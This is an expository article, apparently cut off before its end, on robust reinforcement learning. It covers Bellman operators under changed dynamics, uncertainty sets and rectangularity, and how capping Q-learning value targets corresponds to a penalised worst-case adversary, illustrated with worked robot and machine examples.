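# Clipped value targets and robust Bellman operators in reinforcement learning under changed dynamics

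## Q-learning and the problem of a changed environment

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can over time. Engineers have applied it to games, robots, power systems and, more recently, the fine-tuning of language models. Most of its theory assumes that the agent will keep acting in the environment where it learned. In practice, a robot often trains in a simulator and then works in a warehouse, where the floor is more slippery and the motors are weaker than in the simulator.

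Q-learning, which Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table of estimates of how good each action is in each situation and corrects one entry after every step. Capping the future value used in that correction is a small change that gives some protection when the environment changes. Working out how much protection the cap gives, and what its drawbacks are, requires the standard theory that it modifies.

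### States, values and the Bellman operator

The usual model of such problems is the Markov decision process. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) defines it by a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, a transition kernel and a discount factor. The reward function r(s,a) gives the immediate reward for taking action a in state s. The transition kernel P(s′|s,a) gives the probability that the next state is s′, which depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1, multiplies a reward by γ for each step of delay. If rewards are between 0 and 1, their discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ). This quantity, called the effective horizon, also sets the time scale over which future rewards matter, which is 10 steps for γ = 0.9.

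A robot must carry a parcel to a depot and chooses between two paths at the start. The short path follows a cliff ledge and gets the robot there early with probability 0.99, but with probability 0.01 the robot slips and falls. The longer inland path always gets it there, but late. The reward is 1 for an early delivery, 0.95 for a late one and 0 for a fall, after which the task ends. Choosing a path gives no reward in itself, and each walk counts as a single step with discount factor γ = 0.9.

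A policy is a rule for picking an action in each state. Its value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum of rewards from state s onwards, and its Q-function Q(s,a) is the same sum when the agent takes action a first and then follows the policy. At least one policy achieves the highest possible value in every state. V* and Q* are the value function and Q-function of such a policy. An agent that knows Q* can act optimally by taking the action with the largest Q*(s,a) in each state s.

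To find Q*, one uses the Bellman optimality operator. It turns any table Q into a new table TQ by looking one step ahead:

(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × Σ over s′ of P(s′|s,a) × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Q* is the only table that this operator leaves unchanged. To see why, suppose that two tables differ by at most d in any entry. Their best entries in each next state then also differ by at most d. Averaging over next states cannot enlarge the difference, and multiplying by γ shrinks it, so after one application the tables differ by at most γd. An operator with this property is called a contraction. If two fixed points were a distance d apart, d could be no larger than γd, so d must be zero. Repeated application from any starting table therefore converges to Q* geometrically. With γ = 0.9, 44 rounds bring the error below one per cent of its initial size, however many states there are. Robust methods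 can replace the average with something more pessimistic and keep the contraction, provided that the replacement also never enlarges a difference, since this is the only property of averaging that the proof uses.

For the robot, the three possible next states have values 1 (early), 0.95 (late) and 0 (fallen), which gives:

Q*(start, ledge) = 0.9 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0) = 0.891

Q*(start, inland) = 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855

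The optimal policy takes the ledge.

### The Q-learning update and its target

The operator requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. Q-learning puts a single observed transition in place of the average. When the agent takes action a in state s and lands in s′, it updates one entry:

Q(s,a) ← (1 − η) × Q(s,a) + η × [ r(s,a) + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

Here η is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. The expression in square brackets is the value target, the number towards which the update moves the old estimate. Suppose the entry for the ledge is 0.8, η is 0.1, and the agent already knows the values of the three end states. After a safe crossing, the target is 0.9 and the entry rises to 0.81. After a fall, the target is 0 and the entry drops to 0.72. The targets average 0.891 because one crossing in a hundred ends in a fall.

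Jiao and Li (2025) point out in *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that the Q-learning target is an unbiased estimate of the Bellman update, given the history up to the current state and action. That update is for the kernel that produced the sample, so an agent that trains under the nominal kernel P0, the transition probabilities of its training environment, learns values only for P0.

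With enough data, Q-learning can accurately estimate the optimal action values, Q*. Chen and colleagues analyse Q-learning with a simulator that draws a fresh next state for every state-action pair in each round. With S states, A actions and suitable learning rates, on the order of SA/((1 − γ)⁴ε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, are enough to bring every estimate within ε of its value in Q* with high probability.

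Much of the theory, especially where the agent must explore, uses an episodic setting instead of the discounted one. The agent plays K episodes of H steps each, KH steps in all, and begins each episode afresh. The sum of rewards in an episode cannot exceed H, so no discount is needed, and the horizon H plays the role of 1/(1 − γ) in the discounted setting. Rewards and transition probabilities may differ from step to step, so each step h has its own value function V_h. One computes these functions backwards, starting from a value of zero after the last step. The Q-value at each step is the reward at that step plus the expected value at the next. The recursion stops after H rounds, so it needs no contraction argument. Because the agent may change its policy between episodes, learners are usually judged by their regret, the total shortfall over the K episodes against the best policy.

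### The same policy under other probabilities

Suppose it rains after training, and the probability of a slip on the ledge rises from 0.01 to 0.1 while everything else stays the same.

| Path | Value with slip probability 0.01 | Value with slip probability 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge | 0.891 | 0.810 |
| Inland | 0.855 | 0.855 |

The robot still takes the ledge, so it earns 0.810 instead of the 0.855 available on the other path, and it falls ten times as often as before. The other path becomes better once the slip probability exceeds 0.05, well below the new value of 0.1. The loss is larger if the ledge has several slippery spots. With three spots, each with a slip probability of 0.01, the robot would get across with probability 0.970, and the ledge, worth 0.873, would still be the better choice in training. If the slip probability at each spot rose to 0.1, the robot would get across with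 probability 0.729, and the value of the ledge would fall to 0.656.

Jiao and Li motivate robust methods with failures of this kind, in which an agent trained in an ideal environment breaks down under small adversarial disruptions. The ledge example shows that such failures can happen without an adversary. The Q-value of 0.891 is correct for the training environment, and more data from that environment would only make the estimate more precise. But a Q-value is an average and does not show which outcomes went into it. An action that led with certainty to a state worth 0.99 would also have a Q-value of 0.891, so the table alone cannot distinguish the two actions, even though only the ledge action would lose value if slipping on the ledge became more likely.

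To say how far a policy's value can drop, one needs a measure of how far the probabilities have moved. The total variation distance between two distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. For the ledge in dry and wet weather:

Dry: early 0.99, fallen 0.01. Wet: early 0.90, fallen 0.10.

Distance = ½ × (|0.99 − 0.90| + |0.01 − 0.10|) = 0.09

This is also the amount of probability one must move to turn one distribution into the other, here 0.09 from "early" to "fallen". Chen and colleagues define the distance as the largest difference in the probability of any single event under the two distributions, which gives the same number. The definition also works when the new environment contains outcomes that never occurred in training, such as a rockfall on the inland path. Two other common measures, the Kullback-Leibler and chi-squared divergences, are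 not finite for such a change.

Moving 0.09 of probability from a state worth 1 to a state worth 0 lowers the expected next-state value by 0.09. Discounting reduces this to 0.081, which is the drop from 0.891 to 0.810. In general, if the distance is at most σ for every state and action, one changed step lowers a fixed policy's value by at most γσ times the gap between its best and worst state values under P0. The change also applies at every later step, and the losses form a geometric series that sums to at most γσ × gap / (1 − γ). The gap can be as large as 1/(1 − γ), so in the worst case this bound grows with the square of the effective horizon.

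The losses can be large even for small σ. With γ = 0.99, a machine that earns 1 per step until it breaks, and nothing afterwards, has a value of 100 if it never breaks and about 50 if it breaks with probability 0.01 at each step. An increase of one percentage point in the probability of breaking halves the value, but is too small to notice in a short test.

### What counts as a test-time dynamics shift

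The change on the ledge is a test-time dynamics shift, in which the transition probabilities the agent meets in use differ from the nominal kernel while the reward function stays the same. *JEPA-TTT* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) defines the shift strictly. The states, the actions, how states produce observations, the task score, the starting-state distribution and the episode length all stay the same. Only the transition probabilities change, for at least one state and action. They change once and then stay fixed for the whole test.

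Their experiments cover eight such shifts, including altered actuators and altered contact between objects, in four simulated control tasks. The agent plans with a learned model that predicts the effects of its actions, rather than using Q-learning. When the researchers left the model unchanged after training, the agent scored 0.267 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. When they kept training the model's predictive part under the new dynamics, the average score at the best of ten checkpoints was 0.678. Since the rest of the system stayed frozen, wrong predictions about the new dynamics probably explain most of the difference, though further training might have helped somewhat even without a shift.

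Adaptation of this kind is also a remedy, but unlike a robust policy, it requires the agent to collect experience in the new environment, up to 500 episodes in these experiments, and to survive its early mistakes. A robot that slips on a wet ledge and falls off a cliff cannot use what it learned from the fall. The designer fixes a robust policy beforehand, in the hope that it will do tolerably well from the first episode.

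False observations are a separate problem from changed dynamics. If a faulty sensor places the robot a metre from the edge when it is on the edge, the dynamics are the same as before, but the policy picks an action for the wrong state. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by holding the observations fixed. A policy that copes with wet ledges may still fail when a sensor is faulty.

The word "robust" has a different meaning in work on corrupted training data. In *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues (2019) study a setting where most training episodes follow one fixed set of reward and transition probabilities, but an adversary chooses the rewards and transitions in the remaining C episodes. The learner does not know C. Their examples include click fraud in online advertising and patients in clinical trials who do not follow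 their prescriptions. The adversary may corrupt all the earliest episodes, which standard algorithms rely on for exploration. The aim is an algorithm whose performance declines gradually as C grows.

In that problem the environment stays the same and the data about it are misleading, whereas under a test-time dynamics shift the data are accurate but describe the environment before it changed. A learner perfectly protected against corrupted episodes would still learn the value 0.891 for the ledge and walk onto it in the rain. To keep the robot off the ledge without waiting for it to adapt, a designer has to decide before deployment which other transition kernels the policy should withstand. These kernels form the uncertainty set, and the Bellman operator must account for the worst of them.

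## The robust Bellman operator and its adversary

A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set in place of a single transition kernel. It rates each policy by the kernel in the set under which that policy earns least, and the agent looks for the policy with the best rating:

maximise over policies π of [ minimum over kernels P in the uncertainty set of the expected discounted reward of π under P ]

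The literature describes the minimum as the move of an adversary who sees the policy and then picks the kernel. This adversary is only a device for computing a guarantee. If the kernel at deployment is in the set, the policy achieves at least its worst-case value, whether or not the environment is hostile.

Suppose the robot's uncertainty set contains two kernels, one for dry weather and one for rain. The ledge is worth 0.891 in dry weather and 0.810 in rain, so its worst-case value is 0.810. The inland path is worth 0.855 in both, so the robust policy chooses it, even though it is worth 0.036 less than the ledge in dry weather.

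With two kernels and two paths, one can check every combination. Useful uncertainty sets usually contain infinitely many kernels, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states, so the method needs a recursion like Bellman's. Iyengar derived one in *Robust dynamic programming* (a 2002 report, published as a journal article in 2005), and Nilim and El Ghaoui derived one at about the same time in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (2005). Iyengar acknowledges that an earlier report by Nilim and El Ghaoui contained a robust Bellman equation and efficient ways to solve it for several uncertainty sets, but says they had not proved that its solution is the worst-case value. That proof needs an assumption about the adversary called rectangularity, which has been the main point of dispute ever since.

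### The operator and what its fixed point means

Let U(s,a) be the collection of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows after action a in state s. The robust Bellman operator is

(T_rob Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × min over p in U(s,a) of [ Σ over s′ of p(s′) × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) ]

The only change from the ordinary operator is the minimum, which takes the place of the average under P0. It remains a contraction because a worst-case average, like an ordinary one, never enlarges a difference. Take two tables Q₁ and Q₂ that differ by at most d in any entry, and let V₁ and V₂ be the state values that they imply, which also differ by at most d. Let p be the distribution in U(s,a) that makes the average of V₂ smallest. Then

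worst case of V₁ ≤ average of V₁ under p ≤ average of V₂ under p + d = worst case of V₂ + d

The same argument with the tables swapped gives the opposite inequality, so the two worst cases differ by at most d. The rest of the proof for the ordinary operator also applies here. The robust operator therefore has exactly one fixed point, and repeated application converges to it just as fast as with the ordinary operator.

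This proof does not show that the fixed point solves the max-min problem. When an agent passes through one state and then another, the adversary in the max-min problem chooses the worst pair of distributions jointly. The operator instead finds the worst distribution for the second state on its own, and then the worst distribution for the first, given that result. The two calculations agree if the choice in the first state leaves every choice in the second one open. Rectangularity guarantees this by assuming that the uncertainty set consists of all combinations of one distribution from each U(s,a). Iyengar's proof uses this assumption to show that the two calculations agree, but not in the contraction argument.

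If the true uncertainty set is not rectangular, the operator lets the adversary combine transition probabilities that cannot occur together. The fixed point is then a lower bound on the true worst-case value. This guarantee is still valid, but it may be lower than necessary, and the resulting policy may be too cautious.

Under rectangularity, the agent can achieve the same value whether it chooses its policy before or after seeing the adversary's worst kernel. Wang and Zou (2021), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, attribute this duality result to Nilim and El Ghaoui. The agent also needs neither memory nor randomness, since some policy that always takes the same action in the same state is optimal.

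Iyengar's version of rectangularity lets the adversary pick a new distribution each time the agent returns to a state-action pair, whereas a test-time dynamics shift, in the strict definition of Zhang and colleagues, happens once and then stays. Iyengar proves that this extra freedom does no extra damage against a stationary policy, one that depends only on the current state, because the adversary faces the same minimisation on every visit and can choose the same distribution each time. The difference matters for an agent with memory. Against a fixed kernel, such an agent can learn from its first few transitions which kernel it faces and use that to do better, a gain that a stationary policy gives up.

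### Uncertainty sets as rules for moving probability

In this framework, robust methods differ mainly in the inner minimum. Each uncertainty set determines how the adversary may shift probability from good next states to bad ones. If an action leads to states worth 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the nominal mean is 6.2.

The simplest rule is contamination, which Wang and Zou take from robust statistics. With probability 1 − R the next state follows the nominal distribution, and with probability R the adversary chooses it. The adversary always chooses the worst state, so the worst-case mean is

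(1 − R) × nominal mean + R × value of the worst state

With R = 0.1, the adversary moves a tenth of each outcome's probability to the worst state, which lowers the mean from 6.2 to 0.9 × 6.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 5.58. Wang and Zou chose this uncertainty set partly because an agent can compute the robust target from one observed transition and its own value table.

A drawback of contamination is that, when R is the same everywhere, it makes the robust policy more short-sighted but gives it no special aversion to actions with a small chance of disaster. The second term of the formula then adds the same constant to every state-action pair, so it cannot affect which action is best. The first term is the ordinary Bellman average with discount factor γ(1 − R). In a continuing task with γ = 0.9 and R = 0.1, the robust policy is therefore the one an ordinary agent would compute with a discount factor of 0.81.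 Wang and Zou report that their robust Q-learning earned much more than ordinary Q-learning after training in a misspecified environment. If both methods had converged, a shorter horizon would be enough to produce such a gain.

A total variation ball lets the adversary move probability σ from any outcomes to any others. The adversary does the most damage by moving it from the best state to the worst. With σ = 0.1, the probabilities become 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the mean drops to 5.2. If σ exceeds the probability of the best state, the adversary takes all of that state's probability and the rest from the next best. With σ = 0.6, the probabilities become 0, 0.2 and 0.8, and the mean drops to 0.8. Some authors define the same set using the L1 distance, which is the sum of absolute differences without the factor of one half, so their radius is 2σ.

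The TV ball of radius 0.1 contains every distribution that contamination allows at R = 0.1, so it is the more conservative of the two sets. Wang and Zou note the containment but conclude the opposite. A larger set gives the adversary more options, so its worst-case value cannot be higher. Here it is 5.2 for the TV ball and 5.58 for contamination. Contamination takes a tenth of the probability of every outcome, including the worst, and moving probability from the worst outcome back to itself changes nothing. The TV adversary takes the full 0.1 from the highest-value outcomes.

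Another rule caps the density ratio, the factor by which the adversary may raise the probability of any outcome. Under a cap of 1/0.9, the adversary's best plan is to delete the best tenth of the distribution and scale up the rest in proportion. The remaining probabilities are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, each divided by 0.9, which gives a mean of 5.2/0.9 = 5.78. In finance, this average over the worst 90 per cent of outcomes is called conditional value at risk. It is a coherent risk measure, and Shapiro (2014) connects such measures to rectangularity in problems with many stages. An agent that applies a coherent risk measure at every step is solving a robust Markov decision process, even if its designer thinks of it as risk-averse and has no doubts about the transition probabilities.

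A Kullback-Leibler (KL) ball limits the divergence Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/P0(s′)) to a fixed budget. Iyengar uses a Lagrange multiplier to show that the adversary multiplies each nominal probability by exp(−V(s′)/θ) and rescales the results to sum to 1. A smaller budget gives a larger θ, which changes the probabilities less. For a budget of about 0.021, θ is 20 and the three factors are 0.607, 0.819 and 1. The probabilities become 0.405, 0.328 and 0.267, and the mean is 5.36. The KL adversary also makes the middle state somewhat more likely, whereas the TV adversary leaves that state's probability unchanged.

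| Uncertainty set | Probability of 10 | Probability of 4 | Probability of 0 | Worst-case mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (nominal) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 6.20 |
| Best tenth dropped | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 5.78 |
| Contamination, R = 0.1 | 0.450 | 0.270 | 0.280 | 5.58 |
| KL ball, budget 0.021 | 0.405 | 0.328 | 0.267 | 5.36 |
| TV ball, σ = 0.1 | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 | 5.20 |

Iyengar also treats the chi-square ball, which bounds the sum of squared changes, each divided by the nominal probability. As long as no probability reaches zero, the worst-case value is the nominal mean minus a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. Here, a budget of 0.04 subtracts 0.2 standard deviations, so the worst-case value is 5.39.

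The ranking in the table depends on the budgets, which are in different units. But at any positive budget, contamination and the TV ball let the adversary assign probability to outcomes whose nominal probability is zero. The density-ratio cap does not, since any multiple of zero is zero, and neither do the KL and chi-square balls.

This difference can decide what the robot does. A TV ball of radius 0.09 around both paths covers the change from dry to wet on the ledge. It also lets the adversary place a 0.09 chance of a fall on the inland path, where the robot never fell in training. The worst-case values are

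Ledge: 0.9 × 0.90 = 0.810. Inland: 0.9 × 0.91 × 0.95 = 0.778.

So the robust robot walks along the ledge in the rain, just as the ordinary one does. A KL budget of 0.145 is also just enough to cover the rain on the ledge, but the adversary can do nothing on the inland path because its only outcome is a late delivery. The ledge is then worth 0.810 and the inland path 0.855, so the robot goes inland. The TV answer is the sensible one if rockfalls on the inland path are a real possibility. Otherwise, a designer who wants a TV ball has to give the inland path a smaller radius, below about 0.053, and needs to know something about the two paths to justify it.

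Iyengar had a principled way to set the budget because the error was statistical. After n observed transitions from one state-action pair, 2n times the KL divergence between the true distribution and the observed frequencies roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are next states. For three next states and 95 per cent confidence, the budget is 5.99/(2n), so the 0.021 in the table would suit about 140 observations. This budget shrinks as data accumulate, but a budget for a test-time dynamics shift should not, since data from the training environment cannot be used to estimate how far the new environment will be from it. The designer has to set that budget by judgement or from experience of earlier shifts.

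Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains*, give their adversary a different kind of power. With probability κ, the adversary takes control of the agent in the next state and picks the agent's action there. The value of that state in the target becomes

(1 − κ) × max over a′ of Q(s′,a′) + κ × min over a′ of Q(s′,a′)

Suppose the worst available action is worth 0 in the state worth 10, 3 in the state worth 4, and 0 in the last state. With κ = 0.1, the three values become 9, 3.9 and 0, with a mean of 5.67. This κ-operator is also a contraction, because taking a maximum or a minimum preserves the bound d on a difference. Klima and colleagues prove that learning with a constant κ converges to the operator's fixed point, and that it converges to the ordinary Q* as κ goes to zero. They also allow other controllers in place of the adversary,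 such as one that acts at random to represent a component failure. They note that the method resembles Gaskett's earlier β-pessimistic Q-learning.

The agent can prepare for an attack without experiencing one, because its table already shows how much harm each action would do. But the adversary can only choose from the agent's own actions. So in a state where every action is safe under P0, the κ-operator adds no caution, even if a slippery floor would make all of them dangerous. The operator therefore suits hijacked controls and faulty actuators better than changed physics.

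### The objection to an independent adversary

The main complaint about rectangularity is that errors in a real model are correlated. If a robot's motors are weaker than in the simulator, they are weaker in every state. An adversary who treats each state separately can choose the worst motor strength for each one, although the robot has only one set of motors. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) gives such shared parameters as a natural source of non-rectangular uncertainty sets. An example in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) illustrates that a single unknown number shared by the transitions of two states is enough to make the set non-rectangular.

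Suppose the ledge has two slippery spots on opposite sides of a headland, and the wind can wet only the side it blows on. As before, the chance of a slip is 0.01 on a dry spot and 0.1 on a wet one, so the robot gets across with probability at least 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891. The rectangular adversary wets both spots, which lowers the probability to 0.81. If we ignore discounting and a late delivery is worth 0.85 instead of 0.95, the robust policy goes inland, although the ledge is better in every weather that can occur.

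Iyengar gives an example in which the independent, or rectangular, adversary contradicts a known fact. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball, announces whether it is green, and later reveals its colour. Suppose there are between 15 and 45 blue balls. The probability of red is 1/3 whatever the number. But the adversary can assume 15 blue balls for the first announcement, so that the ball is not green with probability 1/2, and 45 for the second, so that a ball that is not green is red with probability 30/75 = 0.4. The probability of red is then 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, which would be correct only if the urn held 18 red balls instead of 30.

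This excess arises when a change that hurts the agent in one state helps it, or at least does not hurt it, in another. Correlation alone does not produce it. If rain wets both spots at once, the errors are perfectly correlated, but the true worst case is 0.81, the same as the rectangular one. The rainy kernel is the worst at both spots, so the adversary gains nothing from choosing separately. Both cases are common in robotics. More friction helps a robot on a ramp and hinders it when it pushes a box, while a weak battery probably doesn't help anywhere.

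Defenders of rectangularity reply that the alternative is usually intractable. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem proved in 2013 that for general uncertainty sets, even finding the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves all such problems in reasonable time. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) reports that approximating the answer is also NP-hard. A coupled set can force the adversary's choices in many states to agree, so finding the worst case can require searching over consistent combinations of choices. The best policy may also have to depend on the whole history, since what happens in one state carries information about the others.

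With rectangular sets, the robust operator adds little computation. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2003), in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, claim the same worst-case complexity for KL sets as for the ordinary Bellman recursion. For the L1 version of the TV ball, Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann (2018), in *Fast Bellman Updates for Robust MDPs*, give an exact method whose running time is nearly proportional to the problem's size. Iyengar timed the chi-square version on random problems with ten actions per state and γ = 0.9. With 500 states, robust value iteration took about 8.7 seconds and ordinary value iteration took 4.7, in nearly the same number of rounds. With 2,000 states, the times were 650 and 136 seconds.

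It is harder to say how much the pessimism reduces performance. Iyengar tried KL sets on random stopping problems, where the agent decides at each step whether to collect a reward and quit or pay to continue. At 95 per cent confidence, the robust policy lost about 15 per cent under the nominal kernel, and its worst-case value was more than two and a half times that of the ordinary policy. Iyengar suggests that the two policies differ in only a few critical states. These results come from three simulation runs whose worst case is set by the same independent adversary that the robust policy was built to resist, so they do not measure what the agent would gain or lose if the errors were correlated.

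S-rectangularity is one of several assumptions between full independence and none. The adversary still chooses separately in each state, but may face a joint constraint on the actions within it. For example, a robot might have two equally good corridors, and the adversary might be able to block either one but not both. A robot that always takes the same corridor finds it blocked, while one that tosses a coin gets through half the time, so the best policy may have to randomise. The state-action version would let the adversary block both corridors. Relaxing the assumption to s-rectangularity adds little computing time. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (Ho, Petrik and Wiesemann, 2026) presents methods that are often only a logarithmic factor slower than solving an ordinary Markov decision process. But s-rectangularity does not account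 for correlation between states, which is what the critics complain of.

In an r-rectangular set, each row of the kernel is a fixed mixture of r underlying distributions, and the adversary chooses those distributions independently. One changed factor therefore affects many states at once. *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) shows that when rewards do not depend on the next state, as in the definition of r(s,a) used here, the worst-case value of a policy over an r-rectangular set equals its value over the smallest rectangular set that contains it. This is because, as in the rain example, one choice of factors is the worst for every state at once. The link between states that the critics seem to want therefore does not change the worst-case value. When rewards do depend on the next state, the equality can fail, and *Robust Markov Decision Processes*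 (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that the problem is then intractable in general.

Grand-Clément and colleagues also prove that only the two rectangular families allow a solution by Bellman recursion for every reward function. When rewards do not depend on the next state, they show that the robust Bellman equation also gives the right value for some other sets, so Iyengar's earlier claim that it does so only under rectangularity was too strong.

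The headland wind example needs an assumption that limits how many states can go wrong, known as "lightning does not strike twice". With a related family, the k-rectangular sets, past events can change the adversary's remaining options, but only to one of k possible forms. An agent can solve finite-horizon problems with these sets efficiently by adding the current form to its state. The robot would have to notice and remember that the first spot was wet, and it would then know that the second is dry. This removes the excess pessimism, but it requires a larger table, and the policy depends on the agent's ability to recognise changes.

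## Why capping the value target is a robust update

A robust agent normally has to solve a small minimisation problem for every state and action to find out how the adversary would use its budget. Suppose the adversary instead has no budget but incurs a penalty for each unit of probability it moves. If total variation measures the amount moved, the agent can solve the minimisation by lowering every next-state value above some threshold c to c, then taking the ordinary average under P0. In Q-learning, this means replacing V with min(V, c) in the value target. The adversary still chooses separately for each state-action pair, so the objection to rectangularity applies here too.

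### The clipping identity

Let V be a value function, V_min its smallest value in any state, and λ ≥ 0 the price per unit of probability. Write E_P[V] for the average of V when the next state follows the distribution P. For one state-action pair, the adversary picks P to make the average plus its own payment as small as possible. The identity is

min over P of { E_P[V] + λ × TV(P, P0) } = E_P0[min(V, c)], where c = V_min + λ

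If the adversary moves one unit of probability from state s to the worst state, the average value falls by V(s) − V_min and the penalty rises by λ. The move lowers the sum of the two only if V(s) is above V_min + λ, which is c. The adversary therefore moves all the probability from every state whose value is above c and leaves the rest alone. Each unit it moves contributes V_min to the average and λ to the penalty, or c in total, and each unit it leaves contributes V(s), so the sum is the average of min(V, c) under P0.

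It remains to show that no other distribution gives a lower total, including those that move probability to states other than the worst. Let W = min(V, c). The values of W lie between V_min and V_min + λ, so moving one unit of probability lowers the average of W by at most λ. Hence the average of W under P is at least its average under P0 minus λ × TV(P, P0). Since W is never larger than V, it follows that for every P

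E_P[V] + λ × TV(P, P0) ≥ E_P[W] + λ × TV(P, P0) ≥ E_P0[W]

Tang, Liu and Xu (2025) state the identity with the same cap, V_min + λ, in *Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linearly Structured f-Divergence Regularization*.

In the earlier example, an action leads to states worth 10, 4 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. If the worst state anywhere is worth 0, a cap of 6 corresponds to a penalty of 6 per unit of probability the adversary moves. The capped average is 0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.2. The adversary moves the 0.5 from the best state to the worst, which lowers the mean from 6.2 to 1.2 and incurs a penalty of 0.5 × 6 = 3. The new mean plus the penalty is 4.2, the same as the capped average. The adversary doesn't move probability from the middle state because that would lower the mean by only 4 per unit, less than the penalty of 6.

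| Cap c | Probability moved | Mean after the move | Payment | Capped average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.2 | 0 | 6.2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

For any cap between 4 and 10, the adversary moves exactly 0.5. A change in the cap within that range changes only the payment.

The capped average is not a worst-case mean, because it includes the payment. Under the distribution that the adversary picks at a cap of 6, the agent would average 1.2, and nobody pays it the other 3 in deployment. The guarantee that the capped average does provide comes from rearranging the identity. For every next-state distribution P,

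E_P[V] ≥ 4.2 − 6 × TV(P, P0)

If the new distribution is at distance 0.5 from the nominal one, the mean is at least 1.2, and this bound is exact. At distance 0.1, the bound is 3.6, below the true worst-case mean of 5.2.

### The clipped operator and its fixed point

Applying the cap in every state gives the clipped operator:

(T_c Q)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × Σ over s′ of P0(s′|s,a) × min( max over a′ of Q(s′,a′), c )

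The average is still over next states drawn from P0, so a transition observed in training gives an unbiased estimate of the update. The Q-learning target becomes r(s,a) + γ × min( max over a′ of Q(s′,a′), c ), and nothing else in the algorithm changes.

Capping two numbers at the same level never increases the difference between them. The contraction proof for the ordinary operator therefore still works, and the clipped operator has exactly one fixed point, Q_c. Let V_c(s) be the largest entry of Q_c in state s, and set λ = c − min V_c, where the minimum is over all states. If λ is not negative, the identity applied to V_c gives

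Q_c(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ × min over P of { E_P[V_c] + λ × TV(P, P0(·|s,a)) }

This is the Bellman equation of a game in which the agent maximises, and the adversary minimises, the expected discounted sum of r(s,a) + γλ × TV(P, P0). With λ fixed, the operator on the right is also a contraction. For any given P, the term γλ × TV(P, P0) does not depend on the Q-table, so it cancels in a comparison of two tables. Q_c is therefore the only solution.

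As with the fixed-budget operator, one still has to show that the solution of the Bellman equation is the value of the game. *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (Zhang, Hu and Li, 2023) proves this for a general class of penalties that includes λ × TV. With either a penalty or a fixed budget, the agent needs neither memory nor randomness, and the adversary gains nothing by changing the kernel over time.

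The penalty is the cap minus the smallest value at the clipped operator's fixed point, which can be far below the smallest ordinary value. Consider a machine that earns 1 per step while it runs and nothing while it is broken. At each step, a running machine breaks with probability 0.1, and a broken one returns to work with probability 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the ordinary values are 8.59 for the running state and 7.03 for the broken one. A cap of 6 lowers them to 6.30 and 4.91 at the clipped fixed point, so the penalty is 6 − 4.91 = 1.09. Using the smallest ordinary value instead would give a negative penalty, 6 − 7.03 = −1.03.

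At that penalty, the adversary gains 6.30 − 4.91 = 1.39 for each unit of probability that it moves from "running" to "broken", so it moves all of it, in both states. Under the resulting kernel, the machine breaks after its first step and never runs again, so its actual return from the running state is 1. The clipped value of 6.30 is far higher than this worst-case return because the other 5.30 consists of discounted penalties.

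If the cap c is below m/(1 − γ), where m is the best immediate reward available in the least rewarding state, then every state is worth more than c even at the fixed point. In that case λ is negative and no adversary corresponds to the cap. Every target is r(s,a) + γc, so the agent chooses actions by immediate reward alone. In the machine example m is zero, so any positive cap has an adversary.

In an episodic problem, a constant cap implies a different value of the penalty λ at each step, because the smallest value changes over the episode. With ten steps and rewards between 0 and 1, a cap of 5 has no effect once five or fewer steps remain, since no state can then be worth more than 5. Tang and colleagues instead keep λ fixed. At each step of the backward recursion, their algorithm sets the cap to the smallest estimated value at the next step plus λ.

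*Clipped Q-Learning*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, makes the connection for Q-learning itself. *Clipped Q-Learning* claims that capping the future value makes the agent behave as if it were preparing for a worst-case change in which highly rewarding outcomes become less reliable. According to the paper, the learned policy can therefore favour safer decisions over ones that work only under ideal conditions. The paper also reports learning guarantees and experiments with a deep Q-learning method. The identity supports the claim about worst-case changes if "less reliable" means that an adversary can redirect the agent from any state worth more than c to the worst state, but incurs a penalty for doing so. Whether the policy becomes safer depends on c. Tang and colleagues had already published the identity, the mathematical core of the paper, in 2025.

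### A price compared with a fixed budget

A designer who thinks in terms of distances will usually want the worst case over a TV ball of radius σ, with no payment included. The identity gives this too. If P is within σ of P0, then for every c from V_min upwards

E_P[V] ≥ E_P0[min(V, c)] − σ × (c − V_min)

Each c gives a valid lower bound, and the best of them is exact:

min over P in the ball of E_P[V] = max over c of { E_P0[min(V, c)] − σ × (c − V_min) }

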